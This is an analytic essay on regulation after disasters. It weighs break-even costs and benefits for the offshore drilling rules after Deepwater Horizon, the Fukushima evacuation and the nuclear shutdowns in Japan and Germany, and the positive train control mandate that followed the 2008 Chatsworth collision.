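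On October 15 the agency published a second rule, which required each operator to run a safety management program covering hazards, training and changes to equipment. The agency had proposed this rule in June 2009, ten months before the blowout, so it fits the weak form of the claim. A 2013 addition gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work and required outside audits. The drilling safety rule owed more to the disaster. It was based mainly on a report that Interior sent to the president five weeks after the blowout. However, the industry had already written guidance on cementing, and about 80 percent of subsea blowout preventers already had all the remote controls the rule required.

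### Working out the break-even probability

BOEMRE estimated that the drilling safety rule would cost $183.1 million a year, mostly for rig time during extra tests. The rule would add about $1.42 million to a typical deepwater well costing $90 million to $100 million. The estimate left out the moratorium, which may have cost some firms far more. *More Tweaks Than Transformation in Rewrite of Well Control Rule*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, gives rig rents of up to $500,000 a day in 2019. At that rate, a rig idle from late May to October 12 would have cost nearly $70 million.

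The agency put the cost of another catastrophic spill at $16.3 billion, mainly for environmental damage, cleanup and containment. Deaths hardly affect the total, because 11 lives at $9 million each come to $99 million. If the rule removed half the risk, the break-even probability would be:

*p* = $183.1 million / (0.5 × $16.3 billion) = 2.2 percent a year

The rule would then be worth its cost if, without it, such a spill would happen more often than about once in 45 years.

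BOEMRE did not know how much the rule would reduce the risk of a catastrophic blowout, so it estimated that risk and calculated the reduction needed to justify the rule's cost. Firms had drilled 4,123 deepwater wells in the Gulf, with one such blowout. At the expected rate of 160 new wells a year, that implied one blowout about every 26 years, or an average loss of about $631 million a year. To cover its annual cost of $183 million, the rule had to reduce the risk by 29 percent. The agency found no studies showing how much its measures would reduce the risk, but thought it reasonable to expect a reduction of at least that size.

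The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the rule's effectiveness and the size of the loss. The right-hand column uses the $67 billion that BP had reported losing by December 2018, according to POGO. That total includes fines, and counting them overstates the cost to society because they transfer money to the government.

| Share of risk removed | Spill costs $16.3 billion | Spill costs $67 billion |
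|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2% a year (once in 9 years) | 2.7% a year (once in 37 years) |
| 29% | 3.9% a year (once in 26 years) | 0.9% a year (once in 106 years) |
| 50% | 2.2% a year (once in 45 years) | 0.5% a year (once in 183 years) |

BOEMRE's estimate of one catastrophic blowout every 26 years is its weakest number because it rests on a single event. By the usual statistical standard, one blowout in that many wells is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about once in 5 years to once in 1,000 years. If officials had used the same method the day before the accident, they would have counted no catastrophic blowouts and found an expected loss of zero, so any rule that cost money would have failed the test.

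The cost estimate later fell. The GAO reports that the final 2012 version would cost about $131 million a year, which lowers the required risk reduction to about 21 percent.

### What Congress left undone

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. The cap was less than half a percent of BOEMRE's estimate of the cost of a catastrophic spill. It does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and BP chose not to rely on it. In July 2010 the House voted to abolish the cap, but the Senate never passed the bill. Interior raised the limit to about $134 million in 2014, the full increase allowed for inflation.

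The cap matters because liability can make a firm careful without detailed rules. BOEMRE thought that firms were already adopting some of the new practices voluntarily, perhaps partly because they expected to face greater liability. BP's losses must have frightened other large companies. But a small operator could not pay $67 billion, and the cap further limits what it would owe.

Congress also passed no comprehensive drilling safety law. The Interior Department issued the costly mandates under powers it already had, so a later administration could rewrite them without congressional approval.

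### The well control rule of 2016

In 2011 Interior split BOEMRE so that the officials who enforced safety no longer worked for the agency that sold leases. The new safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), published the well control rule on April 29, 2016. Its 342 provisions covered blowout preventers, well design, cementing and monitoring from shore. The preventer had to have two shear rams, each able to cut the pipe by itself, and had to be able to move an off-center pipe to where the blades could cut it. The rule addressed the preventer's failure at Macondo more directly than the 2010 rule had, but it came six years later.

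The agency estimated $890 million in costs over ten years and $1.5 billion in benefits (Insurance Journal 2016). The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of the Interior's Final Rule on Offshore Well Control* cites an industry study that put the cost of the draft rule at $32 billion. *BSEE Proposed Well Control Rule Revisions Cost and Economic Analysis*, a later study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, estimated that a proposed revision would save nearly $1.4 billion over ten years, about 37 percent of the 2016 rule's cost. That implies a total cost of roughly $3.8 billion. Changes between the draft and the final rule may explain some of the difference between the two industry figures, but probably not all of it.

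According to Resources' *Measured Modification to BSEE's Well Control Rule*, over $1 billion of the rule's benefits came from loosening an old requirement, so that firms could pressure-test blowout preventers every two weeks instead of weekly. BSEE assumed that the rest of the rule would cut the risk of a spill by only 1 percent, worth $23 million over ten years, and admitted that this was too low. The stricter provisions cost $698 million, so they would have to cut the risk by about 30 percent to break even. Krupnick and Echarte (2018), in *The 2016 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*, doubt that anyone can defend an estimate of the actual reduction without more research.

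A cautious official could reasonably keep such a rule, given what a spill costs. But the small safety benefit estimated in the analysis made the rule easy to attack. Krupnick and Echarte point out that a full repeal would have hurt the industry, because firms would have lost the savings from less frequent tests. An administration that wanted to cut costs would do better to keep the reduced testing and loosen the rest of the rule.

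### The revision of 2019

President Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, and the revision appeared in May 2019. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) reports that BSEE left 274 of the 342 provisions unchanged, revised 68 and added 33. The rule itself (BSEE, 2019) gives a different count, stating that it "revises or adds to" 71 provisions.

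BSEE expected the revision to save firms $1.54 billion over ten years, more than it had expected the whole 2016 rule to cost. The savings were larger because $919 million came from relaxing the preventer test schedule again, from every 14 days to every 21. The lead writer of the revision told JPT that each test interrupts drilling for about eight hours. A rig that drilled all year would need about nine fewer tests, saving up to $1.5 million.

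BSEE argued that allowing 21 days between blowout preventer tests would not reduce safety. To qualify for the longer interval, a firm had to monitor its preventer continuously, analyze failures and report the data every quarter. Wear and tear was the most common cause of preventer failures reported in 2017, and testing adds to it. Brazil, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands already allowed 21 days. BSEE also compared its changes with 424 recommendations from investigations of the disaster and found that none of the changes contradicted them. It had dropped several proposals after objections, including one that would have let two shear rams share the job of cutting the pipe.

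Critics replied that BSEE had assumed its conclusion. POGO quotes the agency as saying it "did not evaluate the costs related to a potential increase in spills" because it had decided safety would stay the same. The evidence for the 21-day interval included one firm's comparison of two rigs in different countries, too few to show much about a rare failure. The revision also abandoned a plan for BSEE to approve the outside inspectors who check preventers. Firms could hire their own qualified inspectors, who could review the paperwork without attending the inspection. BSEE answered that it had never published a list of approved inspectors, so the old requirement had never taken effect. That is a fair answer about current practice, but it also means BSEE never implemented an important part of the 2016 rule.

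The number of unchanged provisions is a poor measure of the revision's risk, since one weak provision can matter more than 50 paperwork changes. BSEE could have done a break-even calculation for the revision, as its predecessor, BOEMRE, had done in 2010. The savings of $154 million a year are worthwhile unless the revision raises the yearly chance of a $16.3 billion spill by more than about 0.9 percentage points, which is nearly a quarter of BOEMRE's 3.9 percent baseline. If a spill costs $67 billion, an increase of about 0.2 points would cancel the savings. The conditions attached to the 21-day interval make the larger increase seem unlikely, but nobody showed that the smaller one was unlikely too.

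According to Harvard EELP's regulatory timeline, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, journalists reported before the revision appeared that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule. Environmental groups sued in June 2019, arguing that the agency had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.

### The reversal of 2023 and the changes since

President Biden ordered a review of the revision on his first day in office, and BSEE published a stricter rule in August 2023. The rule required blowout preventers to be able to close and seal the well at all times. According to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, firms also had to start investigating a preventer failure within 90 days and send failure data to BSEE as well as to a designated third party. Schuler (2023), in *Biden Administration Tightens Obama-Era Offshore Drilling Safety Rules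 Relaxed by Trump*, describes the rule as a change of course. But Insurance Journal (2023) notes that it kept the 21-day tests, which had provided about 60 percent of the savings in 2019. One of the groups that had sued still expected the new rule to resolve the case.

In February 2025, after President Trump returned to office, the interior secretary ordered officials to consider suspending, revising or rescinding the 2023 rule. The resulting proposal, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), was published a year later and would make only small changes. It would give firms 120 days instead of 90 to begin a failure investigation, end some duplicate reports and let firms keep inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting them. BSEE estimated that the changes would save the entire industry $43,441 a year.

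Two later steps went further. In July 2026 the interior secretary merged BSEE with the leasing bureau to form the Marine Minerals Administration. People who had investigated the old regulator warned that recombining the two could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the new agency proposed loosening a separate 2016 rule on Arctic exploration, including its requirements for relief rigs and spill response plans. Interior had adopted that rule after Shell's failed Arctic drilling campaigns (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). Supporters say the changes reflect better technology and preserve the government's power to impose extra safeguards.

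### Fading memory or changes of government

The party in power explains the direction of changes to the drilling rules much better than the passage of time does. The rules loosened under Trump, tightened under Biden and began to loosen again when Trump returned. If fading memory were the main cause, they should have weakened steadily. Two of the three reviews of the well control rule began with orders signed on inauguration day. The chemical accident rules show the same pattern.

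Memory of the blowout may explain why the 2019 revision made such modest changes. JPT described the revision as evidence that the blowout remained "a powerful force for caution". The industry had not asked for the rule's repeal, and Resources suggests that firms did not want the public to associate them with a catastrophic spill. The revision also left the original 2010 drilling safety rule intact.

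The merger is harder to explain by party alone. Trump's first administration kept the two bureaus separate, but his second combined them, 16 years after the disaster. Fading memory could explain the difference, but so could a greater determination to deregulate in his second term. The 2026 well control proposal, which involved only $43,441, is evidence against fading memory, because a government that had forgotten Macondo would probably have proposed larger changes.

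## Fukushima and the question of overreaction

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the seawall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three of its reactors melted down. About 160,000 people left their homes. By May 2012, every reactor in Japan had stopped, and Germany had passed a law to close all of its own. Critics of the response argue that evacuating towns and closing reactors killed more people than the radiation did, much as critics of the 1962 drug law argued that it killed patients by delaying medicines.

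A response is an overreaction if its burdens outweigh the harm that decision-makers could reasonably have expected it to prevent, given what they knew at the time. A response can therefore turn out to have been unnecessary without being an overreaction. The evacuation, Japan's shutdown and Germany's closures should be judged separately because different people chose them with different information.

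### The accident and its death toll

The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long afterwards and needs constant cooling. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators ran the pumps. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave roughly 14 meters high flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment around them. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 meters. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Its hot metal casing reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which exploded, blowing apart the building around Unit 1 on March 12 and damaging two more over the next three days.

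The earthquake and tsunami killed 15,901 people across the region and left 2,519 missing, according to Adnkronos' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026). Radiation has caused almost no identifiable deaths. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that it had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, knew of no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. The committee thought future effects were unlikely to be discernible.

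Radiation from Fukushima could cause cancer deaths without a detectable rise in cancer rates. About 2 million people lived in Fukushima Prefecture, and several hundred thousand of them will die of cancer anyway, so another hundred deaths would not be visible in the statistics. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson published a central estimate of 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. They assumed that even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk.

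Doctors have found many thyroid cancers among the prefecture's children, but UNSCEAR attributes these to highly sensitive ultrasound screening. *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report (7/8)*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives one of UNSCEAR's reasons. Children exposed before the age of five show no excess of thyroid cancer, whereas that age group had a large excess after Chernobyl.

Adnkronos also reports 3,810 deaths from indirect causes by the end of 2025, including illness and suicide after the disaster. More than 2,300 were in Fukushima Prefecture. Neighboring Miyagi had fewer than 1,000, although the tsunami itself killed about six times as many people there. The nuclear evacuation is the most likely reason for the difference, but some of those who died in Fukushima had lost their homes to the tsunami.

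### The evacuation

On March 12 the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers of the plant to leave. On April 22 it added places farther away where residents could expect an extra dose of at least 20 millisieverts in a year, about as much as 330 chest X-rays. Residents there had a month to leave.

The first days were the deadliest for frail people. A parliamentary inquiry counted 60 hospital patients who died that March from complications of the evacuation. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that the death rate among residents of five nursing homes was 2.7 times higher after the move than before it. The rate differed greatly between homes, which suggests that much of the harm came from how staff had to carry out the evacuation, with little warning and few suitable vehicles. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimated that the evacuation prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation.

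Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, has led the main research on whether people should have stayed away for years. His team uses the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that would be worth spending on the life expectancy it adds. That maximum depends on how much income people would give up to live longer. If relocating someone costs $100,000 and the added life expectancy is worth $40,000, the J-value is 2.5. Anything above 1 means the measure costs too much.

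*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to long-term or permanent moves after Chernobyl and Fukushima. It found that relocation was justified for 9 to 22 percent of the 335,000 people moved after Chernobyl, and for none of the 160,000 who stayed away from Fukushima. According to the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, the Chernobyl results supported relocation for people who would otherwise lose at least nine months of life expectancy. By comparison, the average Londoner loses four and a half months to air pollution. Researchers at the Open University also simulated a severe accident at an imaginary reactor in southern England, and expected only 620 people to need permanent relocation.

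The economist Oka reached a similar conclusion about cost after estimating how many years of life Japan's relocations, decontamination work and food standards would save by preventing fatal cancers. Most of the measures cost more than 100 million yen (around $1 million at the time) per year of life saved, and some cost as much as a billion yen. If a life valued at $9 million has 40 years remaining, each year is worth $225,000, so most of the measures cost more than four times what they were worth.

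Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson published a critique of the J-value study, and *Process Safety and Environmental Protection* published a reply (2018). Such calculations are limited because they treat staying as a return to normal life with a little more radiation. A town that has lost its doctor, grocer and school is hard to live in, especially for the old, whatever the dose. Average losses of life expectancy also hide differences in age. Children are more sensitive to radiation and have longer to develop cancer, so it could be sensible for a family with a toddler to leave even if a retired couple on the same street stays. This seems to me a better argument for paying people who choose to move than for forbidding everyone to return.

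In The Japan Times' *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says* (2016), Thomas said that a temporary evacuation could be a good idea, but that governments should assess more carefully before moving people for a year or longer. The length of an evacuation matters because people start new lives elsewhere. About 85,000 of the 111,000 people whom the government had moved were still away four and a half years later. Fukushima Prefecture now counts about 23,000 evacuees, but many of those it no longer counts settled where they had fled. According to Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* (2026), the 11 municipalities that emptied after the accident have about 18,000 residents, a fifth of their earlier population.

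### Japan's idle reactors

Japan's reactors had to shut for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders withheld the consent that utilities customarily sought before a restart. The reactors therefore went offline without any single order to stop them, the last in May 2012. Two ran again from that July until September 2013, and then none did until August 2015. In July 2013, a new regulator issued much stricter standards and applied them to existing plants, which made them a nationwide backfit requirement.

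Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices, by up to 38 percent in some regions and much less in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how the increases affected deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities. They found that cold weather became more dangerous as electricity became more expensive, and attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

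They concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident. The 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are fewer than the 2,300 indirect deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, so the conclusion partly depends on deaths in the rest of the country. The cities hold 28 percent of the population, so if the effect was the same everywhere, the national toll was about 4,600.

The government also urged people to save power, so price was not the only reason they used less electricity. A pensioner who turned off the heater out of civic duty would be hard to distinguish from one who could not afford to run it. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that the campaigns increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The shutdown contributed to the deaths whether people cut back because of price or civic duty, but the remedy would differ, since cheaper electricity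 does little for people who are saving power to help the country.

Neidell and colleagues compare the winter deaths with the harm from the Fukushima accident, but the shutdown could only reduce the risk of another accident. The deaths should be weighed against that reduction, which they do not estimate. They also leave out air pollution from the extra fossil fuels, and including it would make the shutdown look worse.

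The Japanese public had good reasons to think the risk was higher than officials had claimed. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could hit Fukushima Daiichi, but the company did not strengthen the plant. The old nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. The parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. If the same people had vouched for the other reactors, the public had little reason to trust those assurances. In 2024 the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, so at least one previously approved reactor does not meet the new standards.

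### Germany's closures

Germany had been planning to give up nuclear power long before 2011. Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat* (2026) recalls that Gerhard Schröder's government agreed on a gradual exit with plant operators in June 2001. A law followed in 2002. In the fall of 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima disaster happened less than five months later, and Merkel closed eight of the country's 17 reactors. Parliament then voted to shut the rest by the end of 2022. This fits the weak form of the claim about disasters, since Fukushima revived and tightened a plan the government had just relaxed.

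Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data to estimate how the remaining plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an abstract that gives 1,100 excess deaths a year. Dividing 70 percent of $12 billion by 1,100 gives about $7.6 million per death. Most of the estimated cost is therefore a value placed on lives, which did not appear on electricity bills. The version published in 2022 gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

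These deaths, like the 130 cancer deaths in Ten Hoeve and Jacobson's model, are statistical estimates, calculated by multiplying a small extra risk by a very large number of people. A critic of the closures who counts these deaths should also count the cancer deaths.

Jarvis and colleagues find that even the largest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste are far below $12 billion. The table uses the break-even formula as a rough check and assumes that closing the eight reactors removed all of their accident risk (*r* = 1). It uses the $12 billion estimate and the bottom of the revised range, about $3.4 billion, with the two accident losses used earlier for American reactors.

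| Loss from an accident | Closures cost $12 billion a year | Closures cost $3.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 4.8% a year (once in 21 years) | 1.4% a year (once in 74 years) |
| $1 trillion | 1.2% a year (once in 83 years) | 0.34% a year (once in 294 years) |

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released radiation on a very large scale. At that rate, a group of eight reactors would have one such accident about every 900 years, or a 0.11 percent chance each year. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the closures, the risk would have to be three times as high to justify them. Two accidents are very little evidence, and most of the eight reactors were old, but under the assumptions in the first column, German plants would have to be at least ten times as dangerous as the world average to justify the closures.

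Supporters of the exit reply that several of the oldest reactors would have closed around then anyway under the 2002 law, so it is wrong to blame Fukushima for all the coal burned in their place. They add that the exit may have encouraged Germany to invest in wind and solar power sooner. They also argue that the government could have closed coal plants first, so some of the blame belongs to its coal policy.

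Others reject the calculation itself. Merkel's government appointed an ethics commission, which in May 2011 recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Some members thought that multiplying probability by loss makes no sense for a catastrophe whose damage has no clear limit. Others were willing to weigh the risks but still favored the exit because they thought safer sources could replace nuclear power. A better estimate of *p* cannot refute the first view, but its supporters still have to explain why a possible large accident should count for so much more than almost certain deaths from coal smoke.

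### What officials knew at the time

In mid-March 2011 nobody in Tokyo knew how much radiation the plant would release. Officials worried especially about the pool of used fuel at Unit 4. The head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 kilometers away, including Tokyo. The NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, while Japan's evacuation zone was much smaller. For much of the crisis the wind blew the radiation out to sea.

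Luck can distort later judgments of whether an evacuation was justified. Suppose an evacuation will kill 1,000 people. If everyone stays, there is a 90 percent chance that the release will be small and kill 100, and a 10 percent chance that it will be large and kill 20,000. Staying would therefore kill an expected 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,090 people, more than twice as many as evacuating, so officials should order the evacuation. But nine times out of ten, researchers will later find that it killed ten times as many people as the radiation would have.

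By this reasoning, the first evacuation was probably not an overreaction, though not preparing for hospital patients was a serious failure. The same defense weakened with each month. By the end of 2011, the reactors were stable and officials had detailed maps of the contamination, so they had most of the facts they needed to decide. Keeping people out of lightly contaminated towns for years looks much more like an overreaction.

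It was reasonable for Japan to stop reactors on a tsunami-prone coast while engineers checked defenses that a discredited regulator had approved. Keeping nearly all of them idle for more than four years is harder to defend, because the government could have reviewed the plants in order of risk and let the safer ones run in the meantime. Officials could not have predicted 1,280 winter deaths, but they knew that replacement fuel would be expensive and that cold homes are dangerous for old people.

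Germany had the least to learn from the accident. Its reactors did not face Pacific tsunamis, and in May 2011 its own Reactor Safety Commission judged them fairly robust. The dangers of coal smoke were already well known. Merkel argued that if such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, the remaining risk was more real than she had thought. That is a fair reason to raise an estimate of *p*, but probably not by the required amount shown in the table. Of the three responses, immediately closing the eight reactors comes closest to the definition of an overreaction.

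### Portable pumps and the American vote of 2019

The United States kept its reactors running, and in February 2012 the NRC licensed two new ones at Vogtle. A month later it ordered every plant to prepare for losing all its usual power and cooling. The industry responded with a program called FLEX, under which plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses and stored them on site. The utilities also set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can deliver more equipment to any reactor within 24 hours.

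FLEX fits the cause of the disaster well. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled the permanent equipment, and a spare pump stored in a safe place is useful after a wave, a tornado or a fire. The industry estimated its total spending on measures after Fukushima at about $4 billion, or around $40 million per reactor. The longer refueling outages after Three Mile Island cost the owner of a large plant about that much every two years. The NRC ordered the new equipment under the "adequate protection" exemption in its backfit rule, so it did not have to justify the cost.

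The spare equipment also has to survive the disaster. The NRC had asked owners to use modern methods to re-estimate how large a flood or earthquake their plants might face, and at many sites the new estimates were higher than the plant's designers had assumed. A draft rule by NRC staff would have required owners to protect the equipment against these new estimates. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement. The three Republicans in the majority said the staff had not justified it as a backfit, and that the agency could deal with any problems plant by plant.

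Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that the change left plants relying on outdated estimates. TEPCO had made the same mistake. A case-by-case review can still find a dangerous site, and some plants had already protected their equipment against the higher hazards. But a general requirement would not depend on the agency's willingness to press each owner. The NRC got much of the available safety for very little money compared with Germany, but then declined to require the part that would matter most in a flood like the one at Fukushima.

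### Restarts and regrets in 2026

Early in 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It was the company's first reactor restart since the Fukushima disaster. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and Unit 6 was the 15th to restart, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). In *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance*, Proctor (2026) describes how utilities are rebuilding the fleet with safety upgrades.

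*Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken* (Ziegler 2026) reports that delays at several reactors and a data scandal have slowed Japan's nuclear revival. In November, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem (Paraskova 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi 2026) reports that the used-fuel pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years. It also reports that Unit 6 there is helping Japan meet demand during a global oil crisis, which makes the cost of idle reactors easier to see than it was in 2012.

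Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly opposed it. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that in June a group of former plant managers and other experts told the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible". In *A Government Admitting a Mistake Is the Hardest Thing in the World*, the conservative blogger Welborn (2026) complains that the government now calls the exit a mistake but refuses to reverse it.

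The refusal is partly practical, because dismantling is under way and makes a restart more expensive each year. Japan left most of its idle reactors intact, so it could change its mind as it learned more about their safety. When officials have to act before they know how large a danger is, a reversible measure has an advantage that neither the J-value nor the break-even formula includes.

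## Train control after the 2008 Chatsworth collision

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control (PTC), a system that stops a train automatically when its driver fails to. Accident investigators had kept PTC on their list of most wanted reforms for 18 years. The system was very expensive and such crashes were rare, and the agency responsible for carrying out the law estimated that PTC would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it prevented. Few people doubted that PTC would prevent another Chatsworth, whereas regulators could not say how well the drilling rules they wrote after Deepwater Horizon would work.

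### The collision and the bill already before Congress

The driver missed the signal because he was texting about a meeting with rail fans that evening, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* reports that the impact drove the commuter locomotive about 52 feet into the first passenger car. The line had signals beside the track but no system that could intervene if a driver missed one. One reported reason for not having such a system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, was the cost of also equipping the freight locomotives that shared the line.

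Simpler forms of train control are much older. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install devices that could stop a train automatically, and by 1947 they covered over 14,100 miles of track. But the devices were expensive to maintain, and as passenger traffic declined after World War II, regulators let railroads remove many of them.

The NTSB asked the FRA to study automatic train control in 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB put the idea on its first Most Wanted List in 1990. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) counts more than 150 accidents in the 50 years after Darien that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented. Those accidents killed almost 300 people, or about six a year. The FRA liked the technology and spent about $40 million on prototypes, but it told Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety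 benefits were too small to justify a mandate.

Congress was already close to passing a mandate for positive train control (PTC) before Chatsworth. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the mandate into effect, gives the dates. The House passed a bill containing the mandate in October 2007, and the Senate passed an amended version on August 1, 2008, six weeks before the collision. The two houses agreed on a final text by October 1, after five senators had mentioned Chatsworth in the debate, and President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16.

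So the collision hastened a mandate already under way, which fits the weak form of the claim. But the bill was partly a response to an earlier disaster. In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. A tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine, which killed nine people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes. The NTSB had by then been recommending train control for 35 years without getting a mandate, so Congress seems unlikely to have acted in 2008 if neither accident had happened.

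Jerry Ellig, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs and benefits in the hearings and committee reports on the Act. Congress did have the figures, though, because it had requested the FRA's 2004 study.

### How the system stops a train

PTC has to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering a stretch of track where people are working, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. The law left the choice of technology to the railroads, but most of their systems work roughly the same way.

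The railroad's control office sends the train speed limits and a "movement authority", which is permission to travel as far as a particular point. Devices beside the track report the state of signals and switches by radio. A computer on the locomotive combines this information with a map of the line and the train's position, which it gets from satellites or transponders in the track. It then calculates the train's stopping distance, which can be several miles for a heavy freight train. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), the computer continuously recalculates two curves, one for warning and one for braking. If the driver does not slow down after the warning, the computer applies the brakes.

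At Chatsworth, the computer would have stopped the commuter train before the red signal, so *r* in the break-even formula was close to 1 for a repeat of that accident. That is higher than for almost any other rule considered so far.

Positive train control (PTC) can prevent only a tiny share of all railroad deaths. The Congressional Research Service counts 7,695 deaths in the ten years ending in February 2016. Of these, 4,458 were trespassers and 2,838 died at road crossings, and PTC does not protect either group. Only 75 were passengers and 181 were railroad workers, and some of them died in accidents of kinds that PTC does not prevent. PTC also does not prevent mechanical failures such as the overheated wheel bearing that derailed a train at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

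### What the FRA counted

The FRA estimated costs and benefits over 20 years. The table uses the agency's 3 percent discount rate, which reduces the value of a cost or benefit by 3 percent for each year before it occurs.

| Cost | $ million | Safety benefit | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 8,406 | Deaths avoided | 269 |
| Trackside equipment | 2,903 | Injuries avoided | 204 |
| Equipment on locomotives | 1,614 | Property damage avoided | 159 |
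| Central offices and development | 283 | Train delays avoided | 25 |
| | | Cleanup, evacuation and other | 17 |
| **Total** | **13,206** | **Total** | **674** |

The rule's costs are 19.6 times its benefits, or 21.7 times at a 7 percent discount rate. Even under the FRA's low-cost assumptions, the ratio is about 14. Maintenance alone costs more than 12 times the benefits, so the rule would have failed a cost-benefit test even if the equipment had been free.

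The FRA valued a life at $6 million. Agencies adopted a value of $9 million soon afterwards. With that figure, and the value of preventing injuries raised in proportion, costs would still be more than 14 times benefits. The next table shows how far each assumption would have to change on its own for the rule to break even.

| Assumption | FRA's estimate | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $6 million | $165 million |
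| Harm from preventable accidents | $674 million | 20 times as much |
| Total cost | $13.2 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Benefits other than safety | None counted | About $835 million a year |

Applying the formula to Chatsworth gives a similar answer. At $6 million each, the 25 deaths come to $150 million. Injuries, in the same proportion to deaths as in the FRA's estimate, add about $114 million, and physical damage adds $12 million, so *L* is $276 million. The rule costs about $880 million a year, or 3.2 times *L*. Because this ratio is greater than 1, it has to be read as a frequency rather than a probability, meaning PTC would have to prevent more than three collisions as costly as Chatsworth every year to cover its cost.

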